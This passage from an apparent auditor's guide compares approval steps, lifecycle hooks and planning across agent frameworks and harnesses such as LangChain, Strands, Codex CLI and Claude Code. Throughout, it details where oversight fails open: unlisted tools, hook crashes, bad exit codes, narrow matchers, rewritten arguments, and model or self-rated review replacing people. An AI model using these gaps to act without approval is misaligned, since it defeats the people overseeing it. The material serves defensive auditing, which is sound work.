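LangChain tells developers to write conditions that return the same result for the same call. An auditor can check whether they do by reading each condition and listing what it depends on. A condition that uses only the tool's arguments, as in the `/etc` example, is stable, but one that reads a clock, a database, a file or a changeable setting may not be. For a condition that reads an outside value, a test should pause a call, change that value, reject the call, and confirm that the tool did not run.

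### An entry that disappears

A detailed entry in the map is supposed to list the allowed decisions. Supermodel Tools' *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware Class* reproduces the Python source as of February 2026. The constructor there copies the map's entries into a second map, which the code uses from then on. It skips any detailed entry whose `allowed_decisions` is missing or empty, without an error or a warning. The tool then runs without review, as if nobody had listed it.

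A developer could easily make this mistake. In October 2025 the GitHub user mcavdar (2025) proposed a correction to an example in LangChain's documentation. The example produced an error because the value for a tool was text instead of a full entry. The error trace shows the same line of code in an installed copy of the package. Wrapping the text in an entry with only a description would stop the error but leave the tool without an approval step.

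Supermodel Tools' *InterruptOnConfig Class* shows that the type definition requires an `allowed_decisions` field, so a type checker, which looks for such errors before the code runs, should report a missing field. But Python does not enforce type definitions at run time, and an empty list satisfies this one.

The JavaScript package has a nearly identical line, but it behaves differently. Version 1.2.11 validates the settings first, so a missing list stops the agent with an error. An empty list passes validation, and the code keeps the entry because JavaScript treats an empty list as true, while Python treats it as false. The tool then pauses for review, but the middleware rejects every possible decision, so the JavaScript code fails closed in a case where the Python code fails open.

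The two packages also differ when a reviewer approves one call in a batch and rejects another. The JavaScript code drops the approved call and returns to the model, whereas according to LangChain's Python guide, the middleware runs the approved calls. The JavaScript code also merges the developer's settings with any that the calling program supplies for a particular run, and the run's settings take precedence. An auditor who reads only the agent's definition may therefore see settings that do not apply.

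The finding about missing decisions holds for the February 2026 Python code. It may not hold for the current release, because LangChain has since added conditions, per-call mode and a fourth decision to the same class. LangChain's reference page links to the class at commit `c2f4036`, so an auditor can read the constructor in a fixed version. The auditor can also test the behavior directly by creating the middleware with an incomplete entry and checking which tools remain in its `interrupt_on` property.

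### Strands asks unless a tool is exempt

Strands Agents, an open-source library from Amazon Web Services, has an approval component with the opposite default. Every tool requires approval unless the developer exempts it, according to the library's technical reference, *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*. For each call, the component checks whether the tool is exempt, then whether the user has already chosen to trust it. If neither is true, it requests approval.

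The component accepts "true", "y" or "yes" as approval, so it would treat any other answer as a refusal. To get an answer, it can prompt in the terminal, pause the run so that the calling program can collect the answer, or call a function that the developer supplies, such as one that sends a chat message. If that function returns nothing, perhaps because somebody closed the dialog, the component denies the call. If the function raises an error, the run stops. The developer can also replace the test for what counts as a yes, so an auditor should read that test.

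The trust setting is off by default. When it is on, a user can answer "trust" instead of "yes", and later calls to the same tool run without a prompt for the rest of the session. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* gives the example of a request to delete all the log files in a temporary folder, where the user trusts the deletion tool at the first prompt. The component stores only the tool's name, so a later deletion anywhere the tool can reach would also run without a prompt. Developers can exclude particular tools from trust.

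Google's Genkit library has a similar component. In Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, tools on an allowed list run immediately and every other tool call pauses. In both libraries, the developer has to add the component to the agent. A Strands agent without it doesn't request approval for any tool call, so "asks by default" describes the component and not the whole library.

### Adding a delete tool

Deep Agents 0.7.0, a recent release, added a built-in `delete` tool that can remove a file or a whole directory, according to LangChain's release notes. Suppose a developer had built an agent on the previous version and required approval for `write_file` and `edit_file`, which were then the built-in tools for changing files. If the developer upgrades and changes nothing else, these defaults determine whether `delete` needs approval, because it isn't on the developer's list.

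The new tool has no entry in the map, so the agent can delete a directory without review unless the developer has restricted which built-in tools it receives. The prompts for writing and editing still appear, so a user has no reason to suspect a gap. If the developer adds the same tool to a Strands agent that exempts only `read_file`, the first deletion triggers a prompt.

| Approval settings | First call to the new `delete` tool |
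|---|---|
| LangChain, with `write_file` and `edit_file` listed | Runs |
| LangChain, with `delete` added to the list | Waits |
| Strands, with no exemptions | Waits |
| Strands, with only `read_file` exempt | Waits |
| Strands, with everything exempt except `write_file` and `edit_file` | Runs |
| Strands, without the approval component | Runs |

The fifth row shows that a developer can configure Strands to allow tool calls by default. Its exemption list accepts a wildcard for all tools, followed by exceptions, and the wildcard also covers tools added later. An auditor who finds a wildcard should treat the configuration like LangChain's.

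Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper recommends basing access on permission instead of exclusion because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a developer forgets to exempt a harmless tool in Strands, users see an unnecessary prompt and complain, whereas a dangerous tool left off the list in LangChain runs without a prompt, so users see no sign of the mistake. Asking by default produces more prompts, though, and people may approve them with less attention.

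The same upgrade changed the existing `write_file` tool, which used to return an error if the file already existed and now overwrites it. The developer's entry still works, but a reviewer who learned that "write" meant creating a new file may now approve overwriting an old one without realizing it. An audit of the approval list should therefore check what each tool does in the installed version, as well as its name.

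Deep Agents can also request approval based on the file's path instead of the tool. LangChain's guide describes this for `write_file` and `edit_file`, so an auditor should test whether the rule also covers `delete`. The auditor should check sub-agents separately, because each can have its own `interrupt_on` map that overrides the main agent's.

Outside servers can add tools with less notice than an upgrade gives. Since version 1.4.0, LangChain has passed on the labels that MCP servers attach to their tools, including one that marks a tool as destructive. Developers can use that label to decide which calls need approval. But the server's operator writes the label, so an approval step that relies on it can miss destructive tools that the operator hasn't labeled correctly.

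### Other libraries

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, a developer marks tools as needing approval, either always or under a condition. Unmarked tools run without approval, as they do in LangChain. When a call needs approval, the run stops and returns the call to the calling program, which records a decision and resumes the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this as a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject the action. A vendor could truthfully say that it uses the SDK's human review feature while an automatic rule makes every decision.

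CrewAI, a library for building teams of agents, has a `human_input` setting for tasks, not for individual tools. When it is on, a person reviews the agent's final answer before the task ends. By then the agent may have called its tools many times. If the task is to email a customer and report back, the reviewer sees the report after the email has been sent. The setting is useful for improving written work, but it does not support a claim that a person approves the agent's actions.

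In Microsoft's AutoGen, a person can join a group of agents through a component called `UserProxyAgent`. The person contributes when their turn comes, but other agents can run tools during their own turns, so an auditor has to check whether the person gets a turn after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs. AutoGen's successor, the Microsoft Agent Framework, gives developers more direct control by letting them mark a function as requiring approval. The agent then returns an approval request instead of running the function.

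### What the harnesses ask about

A harness comes with an approval policy, so its defaults matter more than a library's. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of the permission systems in the eleven harnesses they studied. The designs range from an approval prompt for each tool call to no prompts.

Google's Gemini CLI lets the user select one of four approval modes, so a claim about its human oversight is incomplete unless it specifies the mode. In the default mode, the program shows a dialog for each tool call, and the user can approve it once, always approve such calls, or reject it. A second mode approves file edits automatically but still asks about shell commands and other side effects. A third, called YOLO, approves everything and is intended for automated scripts. The fourth is a read-only planning mode.

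Codex CLI uses rules that match the beginning of a shell command and assign it to "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". Users can write these rules in Starlark, a small programming language. For example, a rule that allows `git status`, which only displays information, would not match `git push`, which sends changes to a server. Other rules cover network hosts. OpenAI defines "allow" as running the command outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a rule that is too broad removes both the sandbox and the approval prompt.

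OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, allows every tool inside the project folder by default. It prompts the user before the agent accesses other folders or reads `.env` files, which often contain passwords, and when the agent appears to be stuck in a loop. Later rules override earlier ones, so an auditor has to combine the defaults, the user's settings and the agent's settings to tell whether a particular call will produce a prompt.

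OpenCode's approval prompts are carefully designed. The software parses each shell command, so if the user chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, it permits later `git commit` commands but not other `git` commands. It decides how many words of a command to keep using a table of about 130 entries that a language model generated. An error in that table would make a permission broader or narrower than the user expected, so the table deserves the same review as the code.

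OpenHands, another open-source harness, can base its requests for approval on risk. One component rates each action's risk as low, medium, high or unknown, and a separate policy determines whether every action needs confirmation, none do, or only the risky ones do. Some risk checks are fixed rules, such as one that detects commands that would delete a large part of the system. OpenHands can combine several checks and use the worst rating, and it counts a check that hits an error as high risk. An auditor should check how the policy treats unknown ratings, because it could let an unassessed action run without confirmation.

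Pi, a deliberately small harness, has no approval step for its built-in tools, which run with all the permissions of the person who started the program. Its documentation states this and argues that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi asks the user whether to trust a project before loading that project's extensions and settings, but this check does not cover what the agent does afterward. Users can install an extension that blocks tool calls, and the project includes an example of about 80 lines that asks for approval before certain dangerous commands. If a company builds a product on Pi and promises human approval, the promise is true only if the company has added an approval step.

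Harnesses usually ask for approval while the program is running, so answering often doesn't involve saving and resuming a run. Some approvals remain in effect after the session ends. In Mistral Vibe, a coding harness from the French company Mistral AI, an "always allow" decision persists across sessions. OpenCode's newer permission engine also stores approvals in a database, although it denies by default. If an expected prompt doesn't appear during a test, an earlier approval may be the reason, so an auditor should start from a clean installation or delete the stored approvals first.

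Frameworks also differ in how they handle approvals during unattended runs. When OpenCode runs without a user interface, it automatically rejects every call that would have produced a prompt. This handles the prompts safely, but calls that OpenCode allows by default still run, so the agent can change project files with nobody present. Claude Code similarly denies calls from background sub-agents that would have produced a prompt, while foreground sub-agents can still show a dialog. Gemini CLI's mode for scripts approves everything. Testing a harness interactively therefore doesn't test the controls that apply when a company runs it overnight.

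Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, refuses twelve patterns of command, including those that erase a disk or shut down the computer, even when a user has turned off approval prompts with its YOLO mode. It reads the YOLO setting once at startup so that nothing can change it during the run. But when Hermes runs commands in a container (an isolated environment), it generally skips its wider check for dangerous commands. An auditor therefore has to find out where the commands run before relying on that check.

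### When a model gives the approval

Other systems besides Codex CLI and Claude Code can send a proposed action to a language model instead of a person. The code still has a step that waits for a decision, and that step often has "approval" or "human" in its name, so an auditor has to trace the decision back to whatever produced it.

Guardian, the reviewer agent in Codex CLI, assesses a command in a separate session. Its model receives a policy, a condensed record of the conversation and the exact planned action, and must return its verdict in a fixed format. If the model takes too long or returns something malformed, the code treats the result as a refusal, and repeated refusals within a turn trigger a cutoff. An auditor can verify all of this in the source, but can't determine from it how often Guardian approves something that a careful person would have refused.

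LangChain offers two such components. One, `AutoModeMiddleware`, has a model classify selected tool calls and blocks those it considers risky. The other, `AutoModeHITLMiddleware`, belongs to Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding harness. It applies fixed rules first, then has a model review the call, and asks a person as a fallback. A search of the code for "HITL" (human in the loop) would find this component, but many calls may never reach a person. Unless the developer specifies another model, the reviewer is the same model that runs the agent, so a misunderstanding that led the agent to propose a harmful action could also lead the reviewer to approve it.

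In OpenHands, the model can influence the decision even earlier, because one of the available risk checks relies on the model to rate its own actions, following instructions in its prompt. If the policy asks a person only about risky actions and no other check is active, the person gets to approve or reject only the actions that the model itself rated as risky. OpenHands can also run fixed rules alongside the self-rating, which reduces this dependence on the model.

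Strands has an optional classifier at the same point in the process. Every call to a non-exempt tool needs approval unless the developer adds the classifier, in which case a model or the developer's own function decides which of those calls to escalate. If the user answers a prompt by choosing to trust the tool, Strands stops both asking for approval and classifying that tool's arguments for the rest of the session.

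When Hermes's rules flag a command as dangerous, an optional model reviewer can approve, deny or escalate it. Escalation lets the model leave a doubtful case to a person, so an auditor should find out what happens to an escalated call in an unattended run, when no one is there to decide.

A model may be at least as good a reviewer as a person, since it can examine every command at any hour, while a person who has seen fifty prompts may stop reading them. But if a vendor states that "a human approves risky actions", and the configuration lets a model approve some of them alone, the claim is false for those actions, however good the model is. An accurate description would specify which actions reach a person and what happens if the reviewer fails.

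The table compares the main designs on the questions that most often change the result of an audit.

| Design | Tool that nobody listed | Who can decide | What to check for resumed or unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `interrupt` | Runs unless its own code or the node around it contains an interrupt | Whoever or whatever supplies the answer | Side effects before the interrupt, which run again on resume |
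| LangChain middleware | Runs | The calling program, normally on a person's behalf | Whether conditions can change between the pause and the answer |
| Strands component | Waits | A person or the developer's function; an optional classifier can let calls through | How long trust lasts, and what the function returns if nobody answers |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs unless marked | A person or a policy | Whether the calling program answers automatically |
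| CrewAI `human_input` | Runs | A person, who reviews the final answer | Which actions the agent took before the review |
| Codex CLI | Depends on the rules, the approval setting and the sandbox | The user or a model reviewer | Which reviewer the configuration selects |
| Gemini CLI | Asks in the default mode | The user, except in modes that approve automatically | Which mode the script uses |
| OpenHands | Depends on the risk rating and the policy | A person, for calls that the policy selects | Whether the agent rates its own risk, and how the policy treats unknown risk |
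| OpenCode | Runs inside the project folder | The user, for the exceptions | Which actions remain allowed after it rejects all prompts |
| Pi | Runs | Nobody, unless the user adds an extension | Whether the product has added its own approval step |

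## What lifecycle hooks can observe and stop

Developers often build approval steps out of lifecycle hooks. In the agent library that *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes, one hook prompts the user to approve a tool call, another blocks commands that match dangerous patterns, and a third shortens long outputs. The first two run before the tool and can stop it, while the third runs afterward and can only change what the tool returned. The claim that a framework supports hooks is therefore weak until someone establishes when each hook runs and how the framework uses its result.

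### Five hook points around one deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the model proposes to delete `customers.csv`. A framework can offer hooks before and after the model call, before and after the tool call, and at the end of the run.

A hook that runs before the model call can refuse the user's prompt or add text to it, but it can't judge a deletion because the model hasn't proposed one yet. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) describes a security layer for the OpenClaw harness that scans the prompt at this point and may add a notice warning the model not to obey instructions hidden in fetched content. The model may not follow the notice, since it is only an instruction.

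A stronger measure at this point is to remove the delete tool from the model's list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends this over checking permissions later, on the grounds that an agent cannot try to use a tool it does not have. The program still has to reject calls to missing tools, because models sometimes make them. In the *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) experiments, a hook that ran after the model's reply caught calls to inactive tools on 2.3 percent of turns. In 78 percent of those cases, the model chose an available tool on the next turn.

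When the model call returns, the deletion has been proposed but nothing has run. LangChain's batched approval mode pauses here and shows the reviewer only the calls that need a decision.

The hook point just before a tool runs is usually the best place for a veto, because the hook receives the tool's name and arguments before the call takes effect. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared a check at this point with two alternatives. The baseline agent, which had every tool and no enforced order of work, made 4.3 percent of its write calls before a required verification. An agent that the program moved through fixed phases did no better, at 4.4 percent. After the researchers added one rule to the baseline that rejected any write call made before verification, none of its 467 write calls ran too early.

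A correctly written check should produce zero, so the more useful result is that the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The agent completed 49 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for the baseline and 20 percent for the phased agent, although its runs cost more.

A hook that runs after a tool has deleted `customers.csv` can record the deletion, report a problem to the model or alter the tool's result, but none of these restores the file. Such a hook can still control what the model reads next. OpenClaw PRISM, for example, cleans suspicious tool output before the harness stores it, which is useful if a tool has fetched a web page containing hidden instructions.

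Hooks at the end of a run can save logs, run tests or clean up. In Claude Code, a hook that blocks the `Stop` event keeps the agent working, so an auditor would be wrong to count every blockable event as a way to stop the agent.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* that pressing Escape during a Codex CLI turn triggered no hook until OpenAI added a separate `Interrupt` event in August 2026. Before then, users could interrupt the agent, but a hook-based log did not record it.

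### Hooks that only record

An observing hook receives a description of an event, but the framework does not use the hook's output to decide what to do next. If such a hook writes "deleting customers.csv" to a log, the log is accurate, but the deletion still goes ahead. The hook therefore supports a claim that the company keeps records, but not that anyone can stop the agent. Even someone watching the log live would need another way to intervene and enough time to use it.

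A hook that runs before a tool cannot necessarily block it. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the lifecycle hook `on_tool_start` runs before a tool but returns nothing, so it cannot return a decision to block the call. OpenAI provides separate approval and guardrail features for that. An auditor who finds `on_tool_start` in a product should also look for one of these features and check what the installed version does if the hook raises an error.

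A setting can also turn a blocking hook into one that only observes. In Claude Code, a hook with `async` set to true runs in the background while the action proceeds, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The hook's script can cause a similar fault if it starts a background process to make the decision and then exits. Claude Code stops reading the output shortly afterward, so a later refusal has no effect. The auditor therefore has to read both the script and the settings that start it.

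Claude Code now has 33 hook events. A hook can block 16 of them with its exit code, including those for switching models and compacting a long conversation. Few of the 16 concern the side effects of tools, so the number of events is a poor measure of how much a person can control.

In Claude Code, a `MessageDisplay` hook can replace the agent's text on the screen, while the transcript and the model's context keep the original. If a company says its oversight is a person watching the screen, the auditor should check whether such a hook is active.

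### What a hook has to return

A hook in Claude Code is often a small script, and Claude Code checks the script's exit code. An exit code of 0 means the hook ran successfully, and 2 blocks the action on events that allow blocking. By default, any other code counts as an error in the hook, and the action goes ahead if the script printed no valid decision.

A hook script that detects a forbidden deletion, prints a warning and exits with code 1 will still let the deletion continue. This mistake is easy to make because programmers conventionally use exit code 1 to signal failure. Anthropic warns about it and tells users to exit with code 2 when a hook enforces a policy. An auditor can check for this mistake by reading every exit in the script, as with any other approval code.

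A script can instead exit with 0 and print a structured decision. Before a tool call, it can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that an unattended run can resume later. If hooks disagree, a denial takes priority over the other decisions. If no hook returns a decision, the call still has to pass the normal permission checks.

When a Claude Code hook returns "allow", the tool call runs without a permission prompt unless a rule denies the call or requires a prompt. A hook can also answer multiple-choice questions that the agent asks the user. An approved call or an answered question in a trace does not prove that a person was involved, so the auditor needs the hook settings that applied during the run.

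The same exit code can have different effects on different events. In Claude Code, exit code 2 does nothing on the `PermissionRequest` event, which covers calls that need a permission decision. A hook there has to return a structured denial to stop a call. A `PreToolUse` script that relies on exit code 2 could, if copied to this event, detect every forbidden call without stopping any of them.

Other frameworks use different signals. In Pi, an extension blocks a tool call by returning a block signal and a reason. In Strands, a hook sets the `cancel_tool` field. An auditor should find the framework code that reads the signal and confirm that it runs before the tool does.

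### Hooks that change the arguments

Some hooks can rewrite a call instead of refusing it. For example, a hook might turn a deletion into a move to a recycling folder. As a result, the call the model proposed, the call a person approved and the call the program ran may all differ.

Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe's `before_tool` hook can deny a call or rewrite its inputs before the program evaluates permissions, so the permission rules apply to the rewritten call. This order is safer because a hook that rewrote inputs after the check could change a path to a folder the rules had never checked.

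Claude Code also applies its permission rules to arguments that a hook has rewritten. A hook that asks for confirmation can show the user the new arguments. The returned arguments replace the whole original set, so a hook that returns only the changed path drops the other arguments.

Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, so one hook may find a tool call's original path harmless while another hook replaces that path. The permission rules cover the new path, but the first hook's check may not. An organization that relies on a custom hook to enforce a rule should find out whether any other hook can rewrite the same calls.

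The same problem arises when a model reviews calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, the server reviews the call as the model wrote it. If a hook then changes the arguments without returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call, and the model can then submit the changed version for review. If the model repeats the changed input exactly, Claude Code discards any further rewrite and runs the version the server reviewed.

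Pi's `tool_call` event lets extensions change a tool call's arguments directly or block the call. Pi has no approval step for its built-in tools, so no later permission check will catch a bad change unless an extension adds one. If two extensions handle the event, the auditor has to find out which runs last.

### Calls that never reach the hook

Even a flawless hook cannot protect against calls that do not trigger it. Whether every call triggers the hook is again a question of complete mediation, and the answer often depends on a short text pattern in a settings file.

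Claude Code uses a pattern called a matcher to select the tools that trigger a hook. The matcher `mcp__memory__.*` covers every tool from an outside server called "memory". Claude Code treats `mcp__memory` alone as an exact name, so it matches none of the server's tools. If a plug-in supplies the server, the tool names also include the plug-in's name, and the matcher has to include it too.

A hook's matcher can also miss shell commands. A hook that matches only `Bash` does not cover Claude Code's separate PowerShell tool. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, there is no Bash tool, so the hook never runs, even if it worked in a demonstration on a Mac. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands too, and `Bash` matchers cover it only from version 2.1.314.

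A hook can have a second filter that matches the command itself, such as any command beginning with `rm`. Anthropic calls this filter best-effort and recommends permission rules when a command must be prohibited. If Claude Code cannot identify the commands in the shell input, it runs the hook anyway, which is safer than skipping it.

Some data reaches the model without any tool call. If a user mentions a file with the `@` sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents into the prompt without running a hook on the file-reading tool. It would therefore be false to claim that hooks inspect every file the agent reads. Anthropic describes a permission rule that blocks these mentions for particular paths.

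An auditor should check separately whether hooks cover sub-agents. Hooks defined in Claude Code's settings files also run inside sub-agents and receive the sub-agent's identifier. A hook defined in a sub-agent's own file runs only while that sub-agent is active. In Mistral Vibe, sub-agents inherit the parent's hooks. Pi's example extension for sub-agents starts each one as a separate Pi process, so an auditor should confirm that the new process loads the extension containing the veto.

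Where a hook is configured also affects whether it runs. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read hooks from the home folder on a user's own computer. Users can switch off their own hooks with one setting, but they cannot switch off hooks an administrator has installed as managed policy. An organization that promises a mandatory check should use managed hooks. The auditor should also check whether the agent can edit the hook's script or settings.

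Some designs keep essential checks separate from optional hooks. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework that treats hooks as part of its plug-in system but builds permission checkpoints into the runtime. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a framework for scientific agents in which individual workflow steps cannot disable a small set of essential hooks.

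According to Strands Agents' *Interrupts*, as of spring 2026, a hook can pause a single agent for human input only at `BeforeToolCallEvent`. Other tools running at the same time continue unless a hook pauses them too. Interrupts do not work when the developer's code calls a tool directly instead of through the model. More events may allow pauses now, so an auditor should check the event classes in the installed version.

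In a Strands system with several agents, a hook can also pause at `BeforeNodeCallEvent`, just before one of the agents starts. In an example from Strands Agents, a person approves an agent called "cleanup" before it has proposed any particular deletion. The approval shows only that the person let the agent start. A claim about individual deletions would need a second hook on the agent's tools.

### If the hook crashes or times out

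The framework also needs a rule for a hook that returns no decision. The pseudocode below runs one hook before each tool call. The hook blocks deletions in a protected folder, and only the `ON_FAILURE` setting changes.

```
function handle(call):
    try:
        answer = hook(call), waiting at most 30 seconds
    if the hook crashed or timed out:
        answer = ON_FAILURE        # "continue" or "block"

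    if answer == "block":
        return an error to the model
    else:
        run_tool(call)
```

| What happens when the model proposes a protected deletion | `ON_FAILURE = "continue"` | `ON_FAILURE = "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The hook works and returns "block" | File survives | File survives |
| The hook crashes | File deleted | File survives |
| The hook takes too long | File deleted | File survives |
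| The call takes a route that skips `handle` | File deleted | File deleted |

Under both rules, the code guarantees that a deletion will not run if the hook finishes and objects. If the hook does not finish, the deletion can still run under "continue" but not under "block". A demonstration with a working hook would therefore look the same under both rules. The last row shows that a strict failure rule cannot make up for a missing route.

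Claude Code fails open by default on most events. If a `PreToolUse` script has a mistyped path, crashes or exceeds its time limit (ten minutes by default), the call continues to the normal permission checks. Those checks may still prompt the user for approval, but if they allow the call, it runs.

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can set `onFailure` to "block" for hooks that run a script or contact a web address, so that an action is blocked if its hook fails. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should then block. The setting has no effect on background hooks, which cannot hold up an action.

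What happens when a hook fails also varies within Claude Code. Developers using Anthropic's Agent SDK can write a hook as a function in their own program, and if that function times out before a tool call, the SDK blocks the call. On Windows without Git Bash, some failing script hooks block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Installing Git can cause the same hook to let the call through when it fails. Inspectors should therefore record the hook type, version and operating system with any finding about failure.

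There are good reasons to fail open. Research-Native by Construction logs an error in a hook and continues, so that a faulty hook does not end a long run. Many of its hooks only give the model useful facts, and losing one of those does little harm. But some scan at the end of a turn for violations, such as a citation of a claim that does not exist. If the same rule covers those scans, a crash would let the turn pass unchecked.

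A company might instead send every proposed call to a central policy server. If that server goes down, hooks that fail open let all the company's agents continue without the policy, while hooks that fail closed stop every covered call until somebody repairs the server. Either choice may be reasonable, but only failing closed supports a claim that the policy applies to every covered call.

### Why the order of middleware matters

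When several pieces of code surround the same tool call, their order determines what a person's approval covers. LangChain's per-call approval mode is a good example, because its middleware forms layers around the tool. A simplified agent might have this list:

```
middleware = [audit_log, human_approval, retry]
```

A call passes through the list from left to right before it reaches the tool, so the log wraps the approval step, which wraps the retry step. If the tool times out after a person has approved the call, `retry` runs it again without a second approval prompt.

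LangChain tells developers to put approval before retry and error handling, as in this list. If `retry` came first, each new attempt would prompt the reviewer again about the same deletion. The approval step also raises an error if the reviewer's answer is invalid. An outer retry layer would treat that error as a tool failure and try again, and an outer error handler would wrongly report it to the model as a tool error.

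Under the recommended order, one approval can cover several attempts, so a repeated payment could charge a customer twice. An auditor should check which tools the retry layer covers and whether those tools can safely run more than once.

Resuming after the pause repeats earlier code, as with LangGraph's `interrupt`. LangChain reruns the layers to the left of `human_approval` up to the point where the run paused, so `audit_log` could write two entries for one call. LangChain therefore requires these layers to have no side effects before they pass the call on.

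Code to the right of `human_approval` runs only after the reviewer approves. An auditor should check that none of it changes the arguments, because the tool would then run with arguments the reviewer hadn't approved. Batched mode avoids the problem with tool retries because the review finishes before the layers around the tool start.

### How Claude Code's hook names spread

In April 2026, user-written hooks were a distinctive feature of Claude Code among the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied. By July, nine of the eleven had hooks. Codex CLI had adopted Claude Code's event names almost word for word, including `PreToolUse`, `PermissionRequest`, `PostToolUse` and `Stop`. OpenHands uses similar names in snake case, such as `pre_tool_use`, and lets an agent act as the hook.

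| Framework | Hook before a tool call | What it can do | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `PreToolUse` | Allow, deny, ask, defer or rewrite | The matcher, the exit codes and `onFailure` |
| Codex CLI | `PreToolUse` | Allow or block | Which tools trigger it, and what happens if it fails |
| Mistral Vibe | `before_tool` | Deny, or rewrite before permission checks | What happens if the script fails |
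| Pi | `tool_call` | Block or rewrite | The order of extensions, and whether sub-agents load them |
| Strands | `BeforeToolCallEvent` | Pause for an answer or cancel | Direct tool calls, and tools running at the same time |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `on_tool_start` | Observe | Whether a separate approval or guardrail covers the tool |

Shared hook names make it easier to compare frameworks and move scripts between them, but they don't guarantee the same behavior. OpenAI wrote the code behind `PreToolUse` in Codex CLI, so checking that hook in Claude Code does not reliably show how Codex CLI handles exit codes, time limits or failures. Codex CLI also includes an importer that offers to convert Claude Code's settings. After such a conversion, an auditor should confirm which hooks still run and repeat the failure tests.

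Lists of events also go out of date quickly. Barbaste and colleagues reported in July that Codex CLI's `PostCompact` event had no counterpart in Claude Code, but Anthropic's reference now lists one. Vaughan reports that until Codex CLI version 0.151.0, no extension could examine or change an MCP tool's result before it reached the model, so a claim that extensions could filter those results would be false for earlier versions.

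Other companies now build their own controls on these hooks. Omnigent, an open-source program from Databricks, runs agents from several vendors and applies one policy to all of them, partly through each vendor's hooks. Barbaste and colleagues describe its policy as failing closed. For Claude Code, an auditor would also need to check Claude Code's own failure rule, which determines whether the call goes ahead if the hook that contacts Omnigent cannot start.

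## Whether an agent plans, and whether the plan binds it

Hooks and approval steps deal with one tool call at a time, while a plan covers a whole task. Approving a plan therefore appears to give a person more control with less effort, but whether it does depends on what the maker means by planning. The word can refer to four mechanisms: a fixed sequence written in code, a search over alternatives, a plan that the model writes as text, and a read-only mode that ends when a person agrees.

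### What each kind of planning looks like in the source

In a fixed sequence, the developer chooses the steps in advance and the model only supplies the content of each one. An auditor can confirm this by finding the functions or scripts that run in a set order, then checking that no model output can add or skip a step.

In a search, the program generates several possible actions or solutions, compares them and continues with the best. The source should contain both a data structure that holds the alternatives and code that chooses between them. Prompting the model to consider several options does not count, because the program then has nothing to compare.

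A text plan is a list or document that the model writes and the program puts in the conversation or in a file. The auditor should find all the code that later reads the plan. If only the model reads it, the plan can influence what the agent does but cannot block any action.

To inspect a read-only mode, the auditor needs to find the variable that records the mode, the check that blocks changes while the mode is on, and the function that turns it off. That function shows whether a person, the model or a setting controls when the agent may start making changes.

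### Who decides the next step in 13 coding agents

Rombaut also recorded what determines the next step of each of the 13 agents in the study. In nine of them, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, the model chooses which tool to call. In Aider, the user selects the files and starts each round of edits. Agentless and AutoCodeRover follow an order set by the program, and in Prometheus the program and the model share the decision.

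The 13 agents use five loop patterns. In the most common, called ReAct, the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The other four are generating a change, testing it and repairing it; writing a plan and then executing it; making several complete attempts; and searching a tree of possible actions. Eleven of the agents combine two or more patterns. Agentless, which is only a pipeline, and mini-swe-agent, which has only the ReAct loop, are the closest to exceptions. A label such as "plan-and-execute agent" therefore usually describes only part of a program, so the auditor has to find out which loop contains the tool calls that matter.

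Agentless runs its steps in the most predictable order. It fixes software bugs in ten stages, each a separate script that saves its results to a file for the next. The early stages narrow down where the bug is. Later stages prompt the model for candidate repairs (20 by default) and select one by majority vote. No stage sends work back to an earlier one, and the model never runs commands of its own choosing. An auditor can therefore learn the whole sequence from the code.

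A trace of Agentless can still mislead. When Agentless uses Anthropic's models, it gives them an editing tool that always returns the message "File is successfully edited". No file has changed at that point, because Agentless extracts the proposed edits and applies them later.

Prometheus is a graph of steps, with the transitions between them written in code. Within each step, the model chooses among the tools available there. The editing step has five file tools, while the step that verifies a repair can only run commands. After each step, the program chooses the next one based on recorded facts, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. An auditor can read the permitted transitions directly, but should also trace what sets each recorded fact. If the program accepts the model's statement that it has reproduced the bug without checking it, the model has considerable influence over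 the transition.

Moatless Tools is the clearest example of search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to build a tree in which each node is a state of the task. The program selects a node, tries a further action from it and scores the result between -100 and +100. It then passes the score back up the tree, so that after a bad outcome it is less likely to select the earlier choices that led there. A separate component picks the best finished attempt.

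Finding this code does not show that a given run used it, because Moatless Tools can be configured to run the same single-step agent in an ordinary loop instead.

Search can also cause side effects, because the program may have to carry out an action to find out how good it is. Moatless Tools has a setting that keeps file changes in memory, so it can abandon a branch without having changed the disk. DARS-Agent, another tree-search agent, resets its container and replays the earlier actions. Neither method could reverse effects on the outside world, such as a sent email. If a developer gave a searching agent a tool for sending messages, the agent might send some on branches that it later discarded, and a person who reviewed only the chosen solution would not see them. None of these steps requires a person's approval, so search supports a claim that the agent compares options but not a claim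 about oversight.

### To-do lists

Many agents have a tool for writing a to-do list, which often appears on the user's screen as the agent's plan. In *Deep Agents*, the article that introduced LangChain's harness of that name, Chase (2025) wrote that Claude Code's to-do tool "doesn't do anything" and is "basically a no-op". The tool's purpose is to keep the agent on track. The first version of Deep Agents used the same design.

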